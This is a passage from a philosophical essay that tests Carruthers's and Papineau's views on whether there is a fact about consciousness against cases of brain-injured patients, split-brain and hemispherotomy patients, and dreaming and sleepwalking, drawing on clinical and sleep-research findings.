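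Papineau would divide these patients differently. Someone with aphasia has lost nothing that researchers are likely to identify with pain, so there is a fact about his toothache. The same is true of the patient with akinetic mutism if she is still capable of higher-order thought, or if it is no longer a candidate. For patients with less of the cortex working, the answer depends on which candidates remain. Hawkins reports that minimally conscious patients show some activity in higher areas of the cortex in response to painful stimuli, and that many researchers think vegetative patients cannot feel pain. Others, including the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, object that structures below the cortex also take part in pain and emotion. If activity in the higher cortex and activity below the cortex always occur together in people who can tell us they are in pain, Papineau would say that nothing settles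 which of them "pain" refers to, though most people would take the dispute to be about a matter of fact. There would then be no fact about whether a vegetative patient with only the activity below the cortex is in pain when she grimaces.

### What recovered patients remember

Patients sometimes recover and talk about the time when they could not respond. Hawkins describes a study in which three people with severe brain injuries showed no response to commands in the scanner. One of them later emerged from the minimally conscious state and said she had understood the task and tried to do it.

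Carruthers's dismissal of intuitions about such patients doesn't cover this woman's testimony, because he describes phenomenal consciousness as an essentially first-personal notion and she is speaking in the first person about herself. But he can accept what she says. If she understood the instruction, formed an intention and stored the episode in memory, most of her workspace was working, and she was probably one of the patients whose output is blocked. Her memory is evidence of a fact that held at the time.

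A patient whose workspace really was fragmented is a different case. Suppose a man wakes after a month and says he remembers a pain in his side, with no thought of where he was or who was having it, and that it felt like the pain he has now. His memory shows that information about his side reached long-term storage, so at least one consumer system received something. But, as with a memory from infancy, the image he has now would feel like something whether or not the original state did. Two patients in different states during that month could have stored the same trace. If there was no fact about whether the original state felt like anything, his comparison cannot create one, because he is comparing his present pain only with a present image.

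Unlike the man who wondered about his operation as a baby and can recall nothing of it, the patient has a real trace from the time, from which he has learned something about how his brain was working. Many critics will think he has also learned that it hurt, and that a theory that leaves this unsettled is wrong somewhere. Their case assumes that his memory accurately records a feeling, not just damage to his side. Neither he nor anyone else can check whether it does.

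A defender of the no-fact view might appeal instead to the concepts the patient had before his injury. Unlike a newborn, he had thought of his pains as "this" for decades. Perhaps his concept already covered his later pains, much as a will still applies after its author has lost the capacity to make one. But a will can cover a later situation because its author may have mentioned it. Nothing the man thought about his pains when he was well determined how much of his workspace a later state could lack and still count as one of them. We can ask what his old dispositions would lead him to judge if we restored them to the damaged brain. But that projects a healthy adult's concept into a very different mind, and it makes no difference that he was once that adult.

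A patient's old concepts matter more if he still has them. An injury can leave the connections that support a skill in place but stop him from using them. If he starts reflecting on his experiences again within hours, the ability probably survived, since he had little time to relearn it. He then counts as someone with a blocked ability, and his recovery is evidence that he was conscious before it. If he gets the ability back after two years of rehabilitation, his brain may have had to rebuild it, and his recovery is weak evidence about whether he was conscious in the first month. Recovery doesn't determine whether he was conscious earlier in either case, so an identical patient who died before recovering would have had the same experiences up to his death.

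In the clinical literature, "regaining consciousness" usually means becoming responsive, which can obscure this point. Hawkins cites evidence that 15 to 30 per cent of patients with covert awareness never regain consciousness. She must mean that they never regained it in a form that doctors could see at the bedside, because the literal reading implies that people who deliberately imagined playing tennis were unconscious at the time.

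### Levels of consciousness

Carruthers's premise that consciousness is all-or-nothing implies that the diagnoses from coma through the vegetative and minimally conscious states to full recovery cannot mark degrees of consciousness, though they appear to. In 2016 Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Owen argued on other grounds that consciousness has no such degrees. They doubted that one person can be more conscious than another, pointing out that a sighted person is conscious of more than a blind person but is not more conscious. They also argued that no single scale captures the differences between patients, who vary in several respects at once, such as what they can experience and what they can do with it. For example, one patient might perceive more than another but be less able to reason about it.

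Their paper seems at first to favour Carruthers. It supports his premise, and its several dimensions resemble his point that monkeys are like us in some respects and fish are like us in others. Páleník (2024), in *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?*, identifies two unsolved problems for such accounts: how to select the dimensions and how to combine them. The problem of combining them is close to Carruthers's problem about weighting, but it arises within our own species. *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, a 2025 review, adds that researchers cannot tie levels of consciousness to a single neural mechanism and that each patient has unique characteristics.

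But Bayne, Hohwy and Owen do not conclude that there is no fact about whether a patient is conscious. On their account, the dimensions describe how someone is conscious, so only a conscious person has a place on them. Similarly, two people can differ in height, weight and age while both are clearly alive. Carruthers needs the further claim that being conscious consists in the things that vary, such as access to memory and planning. He takes this claim from global workspace theory, and the dispute about levels neither supports nor refutes it. The 2025 review likewise finds that debates about levels are largely independent of debates between theories.

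A single scale of consciousness doesn't help with patients whose workspace is damaged either. *The entropic brain today* defends studying one dimension, the felt breadth of experience, and finds that it closely tracks how disordered the brain's spontaneous activity is. The paper claims this only within a certain range of conscious states, so it assumes that the people measured are conscious. We would need to know that a minimally conscious patient is within that range before we could apply the measure to her.

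The dispute does show how closely some patients resemble the animals in Carruthers's argument. If patients differed from healthy adults along only one dimension, he could say that they have the same kind of workspace, only weaker, and perhaps exempt them for that reason. He can't use that reason if each patient has lost something different. Such patients have feature F, a partial match to a mature human's consumer systems, and the instability objection works only if some humans have it.

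### Whether a theory has to sort the patients

Dehaene demands that a theory of consciousness help doctors tell which patients with severe brain injury are conscious. Black argues that Carruthers's interpretation of global workspace theory cannot meet this demand. Carruthers's comments to a reader on The Brains Blog suggest the reply that intuitions about which patients are conscious carry no weight.

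Black's charge is only partly right. Carruthers can count locked-in and covertly aware patients as conscious because their workspaces are complete. He can also say that a patient in a deep coma is definitely not conscious if her brain broadcasts nothing. His version of the theory has trouble with the vegetative and minimally conscious states, where doctors most need to draw a line. It counts some of these patients as conscious because only their output is blocked, but it doesn't determine whether a patient is conscious if her workspace is known to be fragmentary.

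He could answer that doctors do not need a verdict on whether these patients are conscious. Doctors distinguish them by what they can do and how they are likely to fare, and the no-fact view preserves those distinctions. Hawkins cites a study of patients with a vegetative diagnosis. A year after the injury, those with covert awareness were more than four times as likely as the others to be able to spend at least eight hours a day without a carer. A family deciding about treatment can use this information without settling what the patient feels. But families also ask whether a patient can hear them and whether she is in pain. Birch thinks that her interests deserve higher priority if we find that she consciously experiences what happens to her. If Birch is right, a theory that gives no verdict about her leaves out something her doctors need to decide how much weight to give her interests.

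Carruthers has a stronger case about evidence, because the experiments with seen and unseen pictures that support global workspace theory need only healthy adults. Dehaene also hopes to confirm the theory in hospitals, by showing that its signatures of consciousness distinguish minimally conscious patients from vegetative ones. If there is no fact about whether many of those patients are conscious, such a study can show only that the signatures correlate with certain behaviour. The theory would then lose a test it might have passed, but it would not be empty, contrary to what Black's argument suggests.

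The reply about intuitions is weaker than it looks, because Carruthers relies on an intuition himself. His negative argument depends on the premise that no state is partly conscious, and his evidence comes from people who are half asleep or going under an anaesthetic. Those people can still notice how things seem to them. A patient with a fragmentary workspace may not be able to, so their evidence does not obviously extend to her. If intuitions about her are worthless without a theory, so is the intuition that she cannot be partly conscious. Global workspace theory does not support that intuition, because the theory applies to her only in degrees.

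## Split-brain patients

Patients with damaged workspaces have lost some of the systems that receive a broadcast. Split-brain patients still have those systems, but surgeons have cut the main connection between their two hemispheres. Usually only the left hemisphere can produce speech, so a patient may deny having seen a word that her right hemisphere has evidently read. We then have to decide what to say about a hemisphere that resembles a healthy adult's brain in some respects but not others.

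### The operation and the cowboy hat

The two cerebral hemispheres communicate mainly through the corpus callosum. This bundle contains about 250 million nerve fibres, according to *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025). Surgeons cut it as a last resort for severe epilepsy, though they now rarely do so. In some patients they also cut smaller connections between the hemispheres. They leave the structures below the cortex intact, and these still link the two sides.

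Roger Sperry became interested in the operation because it seemed to change patients so little. *A little history goes a long way* recounts that he began with cats and monkeys, and also cut the crossing of their optic nerves so that each eye sent signals to only one hemisphere. He could then train an animal with one eye covered and test it with the other covered. In the 1960s he and his student Michael Gazzaniga tested human patients, and Sperry shared a Nobel Prize in 1981 for what this research showed about the two hemispheres (Zaidel and Fabri, 2024, *The legacy of Dr. Roger W. Sperry*).

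In humans, anything to the left of where a person is looking goes first to the right hemisphere, which also controls the left hand. The left hemisphere receives the right side of the scene and controls the right hand and, in most people, speech. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a famous trial in which a patient called Joe looks at the middle of a screen while the word "Texas" flashes on the left. Patients in such trials typically say they saw nothing. But Joe's left hand draws a cowboy hat, and when he talks about the drawing, he has no idea why he made it.

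In another trial, the patient sees "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right at the same time. He says the word was "dog", but when asked to draw with his left hand what he saw, he draws a fire. He never reports a hot dog, although each hemisphere has processed its own word correctly.

Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients behave normally in company and say they feel the same as before the operation, though nobody has systematically observed their everyday behaviour in much detail. Their apparent normality makes it much harder to believe that each patient is two people, only one of whom can talk, although the experiments naturally suggest it.

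### Later experiments

Pinto and colleagues (2017) challenged the classic results in *Split brain*, a study of two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. As expected, the patients could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right. But they could report that something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, and they reported its location, orientation and identity well above chance. It made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words, even on trials where they said they were confident. Pinto's group concluded that the operation divides perception but does not create two conscious perceivers.

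In their review, De Haan and colleagues find that every patient tested so far can detect and locate flashes across the whole visual field. So when earlier patients said they saw "nothing", they may have meant that they saw something they couldn't identify or name. Most patients can also judge whether two line segments on opposite sides would meet if extended, and whether two dots flashed one after the other seem to move.

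Information might get across without the corpus callosum in several ways. Structures below the cortex may carry it, or each hemisphere may have some control over the arm on its own side. Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) defend a third explanation, cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere causes a small movement of the eyes or face and the other detects it. Patients would have had years to learn this without noticing. If Volz and Gazzaniga are right, a patient who names a picture on her left may not have experienced it the way she experiences a picture on her right.

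Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, found the classic pattern in three new patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. In one task, the experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient showed where the touch had been on the same hand or at the matching place on the other. In another, the patient named objects by feel. A fourth patient, BT, still had about a centimetre of his corpus callosum at the back, because his surgeon had stopped early when a nearby artery became congested.

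| Patient | Corpus callosum | Touch shown on same hand | Touch shown on other hand | Objects named, right hand | Objects named, left hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TJ | completely cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 1 |
| NR | completely cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| LJ | completely cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| BT | about 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

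TJ's results are the most persuasive. She insisted that she felt nothing when the experimenter put an object in her left hand, so the experimenter stopped after one trial. Yet she could use the same hand to point to exactly where someone had touched it. The other results rest on very few trials, and NR gave three correct names out of five, which falls just short of statistical significance.

Bekir and colleagues think their findings favour cross-cueing as the explanation of Pinto's results, because their three patients had intact pathways below the cortex and still failed. But these patients were tested between six months and three years after their operations. Patients who have lived with a divided brain for much longer may have learned to use those pathways.

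BT showed no sign of disconnection in any task, six years after his operation. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues found that activity in his two hemispheres was still coordinated, whereas a complete cut severely disrupted this coordination. Cutting the fibres one by one might therefore make little lasting difference until only a few were left. Bekir and colleagues suggest that there may be such a threshold. If there is, few patients would be halfway between one integrated system and two, but we would still have to decide what to say about patients past the threshold.

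### Nagel's five accounts

De Haan and colleagues, who include people on both sides of the dispute over whether a split-brain patient is one conscious subject or two, agree that the evidence does not yet settle it. They also ask how far the right hemisphere can support consciousness at all. The answers to these questions can vary independently. If there is one subject, its experiences might depend on both hemispheres, or only on the left while the right works without experience. The most famous philosophical argument about these patients is about how many subjects there are, whereas the no-fact view is about whether there is experience.

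Nagel (1971), in *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness*, considered five accounts, which Clawlab Research's *Split-Brain Cases and Consciousness Unity* lists. The patient might have:

1. one mind, in the left hemisphere, with the right hemisphere working as an automaton;
2. one mind in the left hemisphere, and some isolated conscious states in the right that belong to no mind;
3. two minds, of which one can talk;
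4. one peculiar, dissociated mind that draws on both hemispheres;
5. one mind normally, and two during experiments.

Nagel rejected the first account because the right hemisphere's behaviour is too purposeful and intelligent to dismiss as automatic, and being unable to talk does not prove that it is unconscious. He thought this organised activity also counted against the second account, since it seems to come from a mind rather than from stray experiences. Two minds would explain the cowboy hat but not why the patient gets through an ordinary day as a single person. If there is only one mind, we have to imagine someone who sees "hot" and sees "dog" at the same moment but has no experience of seeing both. On the fifth account, a second mind appears when the patient sits down in front of a screen, although nothing has happened to her brain that could plausibly create one.

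Thomas Nagel concluded that no whole number of minds fits split-brain patients. *Phenomenal Disunities in the Split Brain* quotes his remark that "the idea of a single person, a single subject of experience and action" is in difficulties. According to *Split Brains*, Derek Parfit reached a similar conclusion about the number of minds.

The fifth account may be better than Nagel thought. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Elizabeth Schechter's 2018 book on split-brain patients suggests that if a mind is a pattern of activity, a second one could come into being suddenly when the activity divides. It is then hard to explain how a single pattern could extend across two disconnected hemispheres the rest of the time. Cross-cueing and the pathways below the cortex might help explain this, but each seems to carry much less information than the corpus callosum did.

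### One stream, two thinkers or something between

In *The Unity of Consciousness* (2010), Tim Bayne proposes that a split-brain patient is a single subject with one stream of consciousness, which switches between the hemispheres as attention moves. On this view, Joe's stream depends on his right hemisphere when his left hand draws the hat, and on his left hemisphere when he talks about the drawing. He never has two experiences at once that are not unified, so Nagel's objection to a single mind does not apply.

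Some evidence supports a shared resource of this kind. De Haan and colleagues cite a study by Kutas and colleagues in which the P300 was smaller when targets appeared on both sides at once than when one appeared alone. But they also cite studies in which the two hemispheres seem to search a display independently and simultaneously. Bayne would have to say that one of the searches is unconscious, or that attention alternates too fast for the experimenters to notice. An earlier proposal by Bayne and David Chalmers is that all the patient's experiences are unified and only access to them is divided. Pinto's results also fit that proposal, although a patient's ability to answer with either hand directly shows only that her actions are coordinated.

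Schechter thinks that a split-brain patient has two thinkers, each with its own experiences, because the surgery has physically disconnected the systems that produce experience. But she thinks the patient is still one person. Neither thinker regards itself as one of a pair, each uses "I" for the whole human being, and together they live one life, with one body and one set of commitments. Her view explains why a patient who never feels like two people can behave like two in the laboratory. It also implies that there are two answers to the question of what it is like to be the patient, and that a patient who says she feels unchanged since the operation is reporting the experience of only one thinker.

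*Consciousness after split-brain surgery* (Schechter and Bayne, 2021) examines the newer experiments. According to the paper, Pinto's group infers from a patient's accurate responses that the patient is a single agent, and from this that the patient's consciousness is unified. Schechter's account calls the second inference into question, since two thinkers who share a body have every reason to act together.

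Defenders of partial unity deny that a split-brain patient must have either one stream of consciousness or two. Suppose a patient in the hot dog trial also feels anxiety, which depends on structures below the cortex. She might feel the anxiety together with seeing "hot" and also together with seeing "dog", without seeing the two words together. Her experiences would then overlap like two circles with a shared region. Many people find this impossible to imagine, but that is weak evidence against it, because people with connected brains bring the two words together when they imagine them.

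Further research could favour one of these accounts. De Haan and colleagues suggest asking a patient to freely choose one of four images to imagine, and using brain scans to read the choice from each hemisphere separately. If the choices did not match over many trials, it would be hard to argue that a single subject was making them.

### Why counting is a different problem

Nagel thought there was no answer to how many minds a split-brain patient has. "There is at least one conscious subject here" can still be true of the patient when neither "there is exactly one" nor "there are exactly two" is. Similarly, where a lake narrows to a shallow channel, there may be no fact about whether it is one lake or two, though there is definitely water in it. Nagel's view therefore doesn't clearly support the critics in the dispute about animals, even though it implies that some questions about the minds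 of human adults who walk, talk and hold down jobs have no answer.

Nagel's argument depends on there being experience in both hemispheres. If the right hemisphere were an automaton, there would clearly be just one mind, in the left hemisphere. The puzzle about how many minds there are arises only for someone who agrees with Nagel that seeing "Texas" was conscious. The instability objection requires an example of a human for whom there is no fact about whether she is conscious, so the puzzle doesn't support it.

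It may still be a problem for the premise that consciousness is all-or-nothing. De Haan and colleagues mention the suggestion that a patient might have a fractional number of first-person perspectives, such as one and a half, and remark that having a perspective at all might then be a matter of degree. Carruthers would have to reject that last step. He could argue that each of the patient's experiences might be wholly conscious even if there were no fact about how to group them into subjects.

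### The right hemisphere by itself

The no-fact arguments apply more directly to the second question, whether the right hemisphere has any experience. They imply that the patient as a whole is definitely conscious, because she can reflect on her experiences and say what she sees on her right. The remaining question is whether there was anything it was like to see "Texas", for her or for anyone.

According to most scientific theories, cutting the corpus callosum splits consciousness in two. De Haan and colleagues think global workspace theory probably implies two separate consciousnesses, because each hemisphere can broadcast from its own prefrontal hub. In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, Giulio Tononi says that consciousness is integrated information, and that the cut replaces one large integrated system with two smaller ones. He says that the right hemisphere "also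 appears to be conscious". In Victor Lamme's theory, however, the contents of experience don't have to be integrated, so a single mind could survive the cut with experiences from both sides.

The right hemisphere is a difficult case for Carruthers because it only partly matches a mature human's consumer systems. It can remember a word long enough to guide the left hand through a drawing, and it shares in the emotions that depend on structures below the cortex. In most patients it cannot produce speech, and how much it understands varies. When Bekir and colleagues asked TJ to make simple gestures with her left hand, such as a thumbs-up, she made 4 out of 12 correctly. She made all 9 correctly when she could copy the experimenter, so her right hemisphere probably did not understand the words. On command, LJ made 0 out of 3 and NR made 5 out of 6.

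On the negative argument, TJ's right hemisphere therefore seems to be in the same position as a monkey's brain. NR's is closer to that of the man with severe aphasia, who might still count as conscious on any reasonable weighting of the systems he has left. Language in the right hemisphere can also improve over the years after surgery. If the aphasic man does count as conscious, then a patient's right hemisphere that could recognise faces and draw hats throughout might begin with no fact about whether it is conscious and become definitely conscious as its vocabulary grew.

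In his positive argument, Carruthers asks whether the right hemisphere can think of its own perceptual states as "this". Before the operation, the patient had this ability with her whole brain, and nobody knows how much of it depended on the left hemisphere. There are three pieces of evidence, all indirect.

Each hemisphere can recognise a photograph of the patient as a picture of herself, but someone could recognise her own face without thinking about an experience. The confidence ratings in Pinto's experiments are better evidence of such thinking, because a person who rates how sure she is that she saw something is judging her own perception. But if the patient answers equally well in words, we cannot tell which hemisphere produced the rating. The best evidence may be that the right hemisphere can follow complicated instructions, including some that, like the tennis task, require attention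 to mental imagery. The free-choice experiment that De Haan and colleagues propose would test whether the right hemisphere can do this independently, but even if it can, attending to an image is not quite the same as thinking of it as "this".

If the right hemisphere cannot form such thoughts, Carruthers's test gives different results depending on whether we take the creature to be the whole patient or the right hemisphere. The whole patient already has the dispositions to judge, but they depend on her left hemisphere and do not extend to the word "Texas". She would not count seeing the word among her states of this sort, so her seeing it would be unconscious, like the vision of the patient who could post a card through a slot she could not describe. If the creature is the right hemisphere, the test cannot be evaluated, and there is no fact about whether it experienced the word.

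The number of subjects matters to whether there was experience only on Carruthers's test. Nagel could leave the number open and still say that seeing "Texas" was conscious. Carruthers can't, because his test depends on what a creature would judge, and here there may be no fact about where one creature ends and another begins. He could consistently say that there is no fact in either case, but the absence of a fact would then affect half of what a talking, self-aware adult sees.

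Critics can also compare split-brain patients with people who have only one hemisphere. Surgeons sometimes remove or completely disconnect the other, and Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, note that patients recover at least some of their abilities and can report their internal states. If TJ would be conscious after a surgeon removed her left hemisphere, it is hard to see how the presence of a disconnected left hemisphere could make her right one less conscious. This argument works best if the survivor is someone like TJ, whose right hemisphere cannot talk. But the patients who report their states after such operations are often children whose remaining hemisphere has learned to talk. Carruthers could say that there is no fact about whether a mute adult survivor is conscious, as he does about some other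 patients with brain damage.

Papineau would start from reports, and split-brain patients give conflicting ones. Joe said he did not see the word "Texas", but the drawing he made with his left hand indicates that he did. In people with an intact corpus callosum, visual activity in the right hemisphere is normally connected to the speech areas of the left, so two candidates for visual experience occur together: the activity alone, and the activity with its connection. In Joe, the activity occurs without the connection. But his case, like that of the silicon doppelganger, does not help us decide between the candidates, because each predicts both the denial and the drawing. If both remain candidates, there is no fact about whether Joe consciously saw "Texas".

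Papineau, unlike Carruthers, could argue that a connection to speech was never a serious candidate, since people with aphasia can give good evidence of pain by pointing to a painful tooth. He would then need a reason to count pointing and drawing as reports. Scientists already count them in other patients, so refusing to count Joe's drawing would look arbitrary. If it counts, the activity alone is sufficient and Joe consciously saw the word.

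### Cortex cut off from the rest of the brain

A split-brain patient's right hemisphere still receives signals from her eyes and skin, and from structures below the cortex that keep her awake. In hemispherotomy, a different operation for severe childhood epilepsy, surgeons cut all of these connections to one hemisphere but leave its cortex in the skull with its blood supply. No signals from outside can then reach that cortex, except smell in some cases, and its activity can't affect the child's behaviour. If it supports any experience, no one else will get a report of it, including the child who talks to the doctors.

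Two earlier studies used brain scans to look for signs of awareness in such cortex. One study, which scanned two children, found a pattern like that of minimally conscious patients. A larger study found that networks active during daydreaming were still present, and discussed the possibility of an "island of awareness", cut off from the world but still having something like dreams. But the same networks can persist in coma and under general anaesthesia, so they are weak evidence of experience.

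Colombo and colleagues instead compared electrical recordings from ten awake children before and after surgery. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven and a large part of one in the other three. Between seven months and three years after the operation, slow waves dominated the disconnected cortex while the opposite side remained in its waking state. The team measured how far the signal's power had shifted from fast to slow frequencies and compared the results with recordings from 44 healthy children, awake and asleep. In nine of the ten patients, the value for the isolated cortex fell outside the waking range, and the patients' average lay between two of the deeper stages of sleep. The waves were smaller and longer than in ordinary sleep, and there were none of the short bursts of faster activity that the thalamus normally helps to produce.

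The loss of the corpus callosum cannot explain this, because the opposite hemisphere had lost the same connections and its recordings stayed close to those of waking children. *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation* also found that cutting the corpus callosum in adults does not allow one hemisphere to sleep while the other is awake. So the findings on isolated cortex are no reason to think that a split-brain patient's right hemisphere is asleep or unconscious while the patient talks.

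Carruthers and Papineau can both accept that there is a fact about whether the isolated cortex in Colombo's recordings is conscious. If slow waves prevent the lasting, widespread activity that broadcasting requires, nothing enters a workspace, and the cortex is not conscious on Carruthers's view. If the slow waves also remove every physical property that might be consciousness, it is not conscious on Papineau's view either. Extreme isolation therefore does not by itself make it indeterminate whether the cortex is conscious.

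The conclusion would change if a region of the cortex turned out to be awake. Scalp recordings can miss activity in a small area, and Colombo and colleagues recommend recording inside the skull when a patient's treatment already requires it. An active region might broadcast to areas for memory and planning but to nothing that produces speech, movement or bodily emotion. The negative argument would then imply that there is probably no fact about whether the region was conscious. But if an eleven-year-old's isolated left hemisphere could still think of its own states as "this", the positive argument would imply that it was definitely conscious, even though it could not show that it was or hear a request to imagine playing tennis.

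Colombo and colleagues say only that their recordings are consistent with absent or reduced awareness. People with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, are awake and responsive despite very prominent slow waves. Some people woken by researchers from deep sleep, when slow waves also dominate the cortex, say they were dreaming.

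## Dreaming, dreamless sleep and falling asleep

A healthy woman can think about her own headache at bedtime, but a few hours later, in the middle of a dream, she usually can't think about any of her experiences. By breakfast she can again. She is an adult human with no history of brain injury, so if there is no fact about whether she feels anything during the dream, the reason can't be her species, age or medical history. Researchers can also wake her and ask, which they can't do with a newborn or an unresponsive patient.

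Carruthers gives dreams as an example of states that are both access conscious and phenomenally conscious. His arguments therefore ought to imply that ordinary dreamers are definitely conscious. If they don't, he has to give up either the example or the arguments. The problem would disappear if dreams were not experiences, as a few philosophers have claimed.

### Malcolm, Dennett and their critics

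Norman Malcolm argued in 1956, and at greater length in 1959, that nobody has experiences in sound sleep. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015), he thought this followed from the meaning of the words, because a person who is conscious in any way is not sound asleep. We learn the word "dream" from people who tell their dreams after waking, and Malcolm concluded that such reports are our only criterion for whether someone dreamt. He held that having a thought in a dream doesn't imply having it while asleep, just as climbing a mountain in a dream doesn't imply climbing one while asleep. He also thought that if scientists used brain recordings to decide when people dream, they would be changing the concept of dreaming rather than learning about dreams.

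Critics replied that we can be justified in believing that sleepers have experiences without a strict criterion, as long as the belief is part of the simplest and most plausible explanation of what we observe. Thomas Nagel added in 1959 that even if Malcolm was right about the word "experience", it would not follow that nothing goes on in our minds while we dream. Like Malcolm, Carruthers draws a conclusion about other minds from the way we use a concept, but he can accept Nagel's point because he does not deny that plenty goes on in a monkey's mind.

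Daniel Dennett raised a different doubt in *Are Dreams Experiences?* (1976). Perhaps the brain puts a dream together without anyone experiencing it and inserts it into memory as the person wakes, like a prerecorded cassette. The person would then experience remembering the dream but not the dream itself. In the nineteenth century, Alfred Maury described a long dream about the French Revolution that ended at the guillotine, just as his headboard fell on his neck. It is hard to see how the dream could have built up to an accident that had not yet happened, and Maury suggested that the whole story appeared in an instant as he woke.

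Malcolm thought that a person's report on waking settles whether they dreamed. Dennett thought that it settles very little, because the person would say the same thing whether they had experienced the dream or only acquired a memory of it. He later raised the same doubt about memories of waking life. On Carruthers's theory, there should still be a fact about which happened to Maury, since his brain either broadcast scenes from the French Revolution before he woke or did not.

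Jennifer Windt has argued that dream reports are trustworthy under the right conditions, such as when an experimenter wakes someone at a chosen moment in a laboratory and immediately asks what they were experiencing. This does not mean trusting everything people say about their dreams, such as whether they dream in colour. Most philosophers now agree with Windt that dreams are experiences. Stoneham (2017) is an exception. He thinks that any evidence we have for the felt character of dreams already assumes a theory, so we may choose the account of dreaming that best fits our theory of perception.

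### Waking people to ask

Sleep researchers divide the night into rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, in which brain activity looks much like that of a waking person, and non-REM sleep, which deepens from stage 1 to stage 3 and in which large, slow electrical waves become more common. For many years most of them identified dreaming with REM sleep. Stucky (2025), in *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!*, reviewed 69 studies from 2000 to 2024 in which experimenters woke healthy people and asked what they had been experiencing. The average percentages show that people often report experiences from every stage:

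| Stage of sleep | Experience with content | Experience, but no content recalled | No experience reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-REM stage 1 | 84.9 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Non-REM stage 2 | 53.2 | 22.0 | 35.9 |
| Non-REM stage 3 | 50.8 | 28.9 | 21.1 |
| REM | 83.4 | 7.1 | 13.2 |

The rows don't add up to 100 because only 22 of the studies recorded the last two kinds of answer.

Researchers use the term "white dream" when a person is sure that something was going through her mind during sleep but can't say what. Windt suggests that some white dreams may be experiences with almost no content. Others think they are dreams that the person has forgotten or that were faint to begin with.

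Forgetting explains some of the missing reports. In Stucky's analysis, people recalled an experience about 10 percentage points more often when the experimenter woke them by calling their name than when an alarm woke them, and the difference was about 20 points in non-REM sleep. The comparison is between different studies, so other differences between them may have contributed. But the method of waking someone can hardly affect what she experienced beforehand, so her report that "I wasn't experiencing anything" is weak evidence that she wasn't.

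In *The neural correlates of dreaming* (2017), Siclari, Baird and colleagues compared brain activity in sleepers who reported experiences with activity in those who did not. They recorded from 256 electrodes and made the comparison within a single stage of sleep, so the stage could not explain the result. One experiment involved 32 people and 233 awakenings, and another 7 trained people and 815 awakenings. When people reported an experience, there had been less slow activity just beforehand in a region at the back of the cortex. This was true in both REM and non-REM sleep. During this kind of slow activity, groups of neurons briefly stop firing, which keeps areas of the cortex from influencing one another in a stable way.

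In a third experiment, the team monitored this region in seven new sleepers and woke them from non-REM sleep when a computer predicted either a dream or no experience. The team discarded 22 of the 84 awakenings because of faulty recordings. In the remaining 62, the sleepers' answers matched 33 of 36 predictions of a dream and 21 of 26 predictions of no experience.

In slow activity, white dreams resembled dreams with content and differed from reports of no experience. In fast activity, which often reflects neurons firing at a high rate, white dreams did not differ from reports of no experience, whereas dreams with content showed more fast activity than those reports in frontal and parietal areas. If the activity at the back of the brain is enough for experience, people who report white dreams are right that they were experiencing something. A global workspace theorist might instead say that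 content has to reach the frontal areas to be experienced, and would then have to say either that these people are mistaken or that the content got there too briefly for them to store it.

One member of the team, Lampros Perogamvros, told The Scientist that the study shows that consciousness depends on a restricted region at the back of the brain, not on a broad network that includes the frontal lobes. That would undermine the first premise of Carruthers's negative argument. But the same article, *Scientists Identify More Precise Neural Correlates of Dreaming*, also quotes the sleep researcher Robert Stickgold, who thinks the data show only that the region is involved. Later results support his caution. *EEG microstates of dreams* links non-REM dreaming to a network in the middle of the prefrontal cortex. *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet*, a commentary on the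 2017 study, lists some partial replications and one clear failure to replicate, by Wong and colleagues. They used the same method of repeated awakenings but analysed the recordings without knowing what the sleepers had said.

### Signals from people who are still asleep

All these reports come after waking, so on their own they don't refute Dennett. Lucid dreamers, who know that they are dreaming, can give evidence while they dream. In experiments since the late 1970s, they have agreed before going to sleep to move their eyes in a pattern, such as right, left, right, left, once they realise they are dreaming. Recordings show the pattern clearly while they are still asleep. By signalling at the start and end of an activity, they have also shown that dreamed actions take time, and that some take slightly longer than in waking life. In other experiments, lucid dreamers have responded to sounds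 that the experimenter played.

So at least some dreams are not memories that the brain inserts at the moment of waking. Malcolm might not have accepted this. The 2015 text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that he thought a person who talks in her sleep is partly awake, and he could have said the same of someone who signals with her eyes. But if every sign of thought in a sleeper shows that she isn't really asleep, then his claim that nobody thinks in sound sleep is only about how he uses the phrase "sound sleep".

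Lucid dreamers, however, differ from ordinary dreamers in the respect that matters to Carruthers. Someone who realises that she is dreaming is thinking about her own state of mind, and she may well be able to think of a dreamed pain as "this". Ordinary dreamers raise a problem for him because they simply run from the dog, without thinking about their own state of mind.

Some ordinary dreamers give evidence of their dreams while they are asleep. Most people's muscles go limp in REM sleep, but in people with REM sleep behaviour disorder they don't, and these patients may kick, run or fight off a dreamed attacker. When they wake, they often describe dreams that match their movements, so their brains were evidently representing the dreamed events before they woke. The simplest explanation is that they experienced these events and remember them, though a follower of Dennett could say that the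 brain produced both the movements and the later memory without any experience at the time.

Carruthers treats sleepwalking as an example of such unconscious control, but he may be wrong about many sleepwalkers. Cataldi, Stephan and colleagues (2024), in *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams*, recorded episodes of sleepwalking and similar behaviour and interviewed people immediately afterwards. The participants described an experience in 56 per cent of cases, said they had forgotten the experience in another 25 per cent, and reported no experience in 19 per cent. The brain activity before episodes with experience also resembled what earlier studies had found before dreams. If these reports are accurate, people can walk around furniture while dreaming, so sleepwalking is not a clear example of behaviour without experience.

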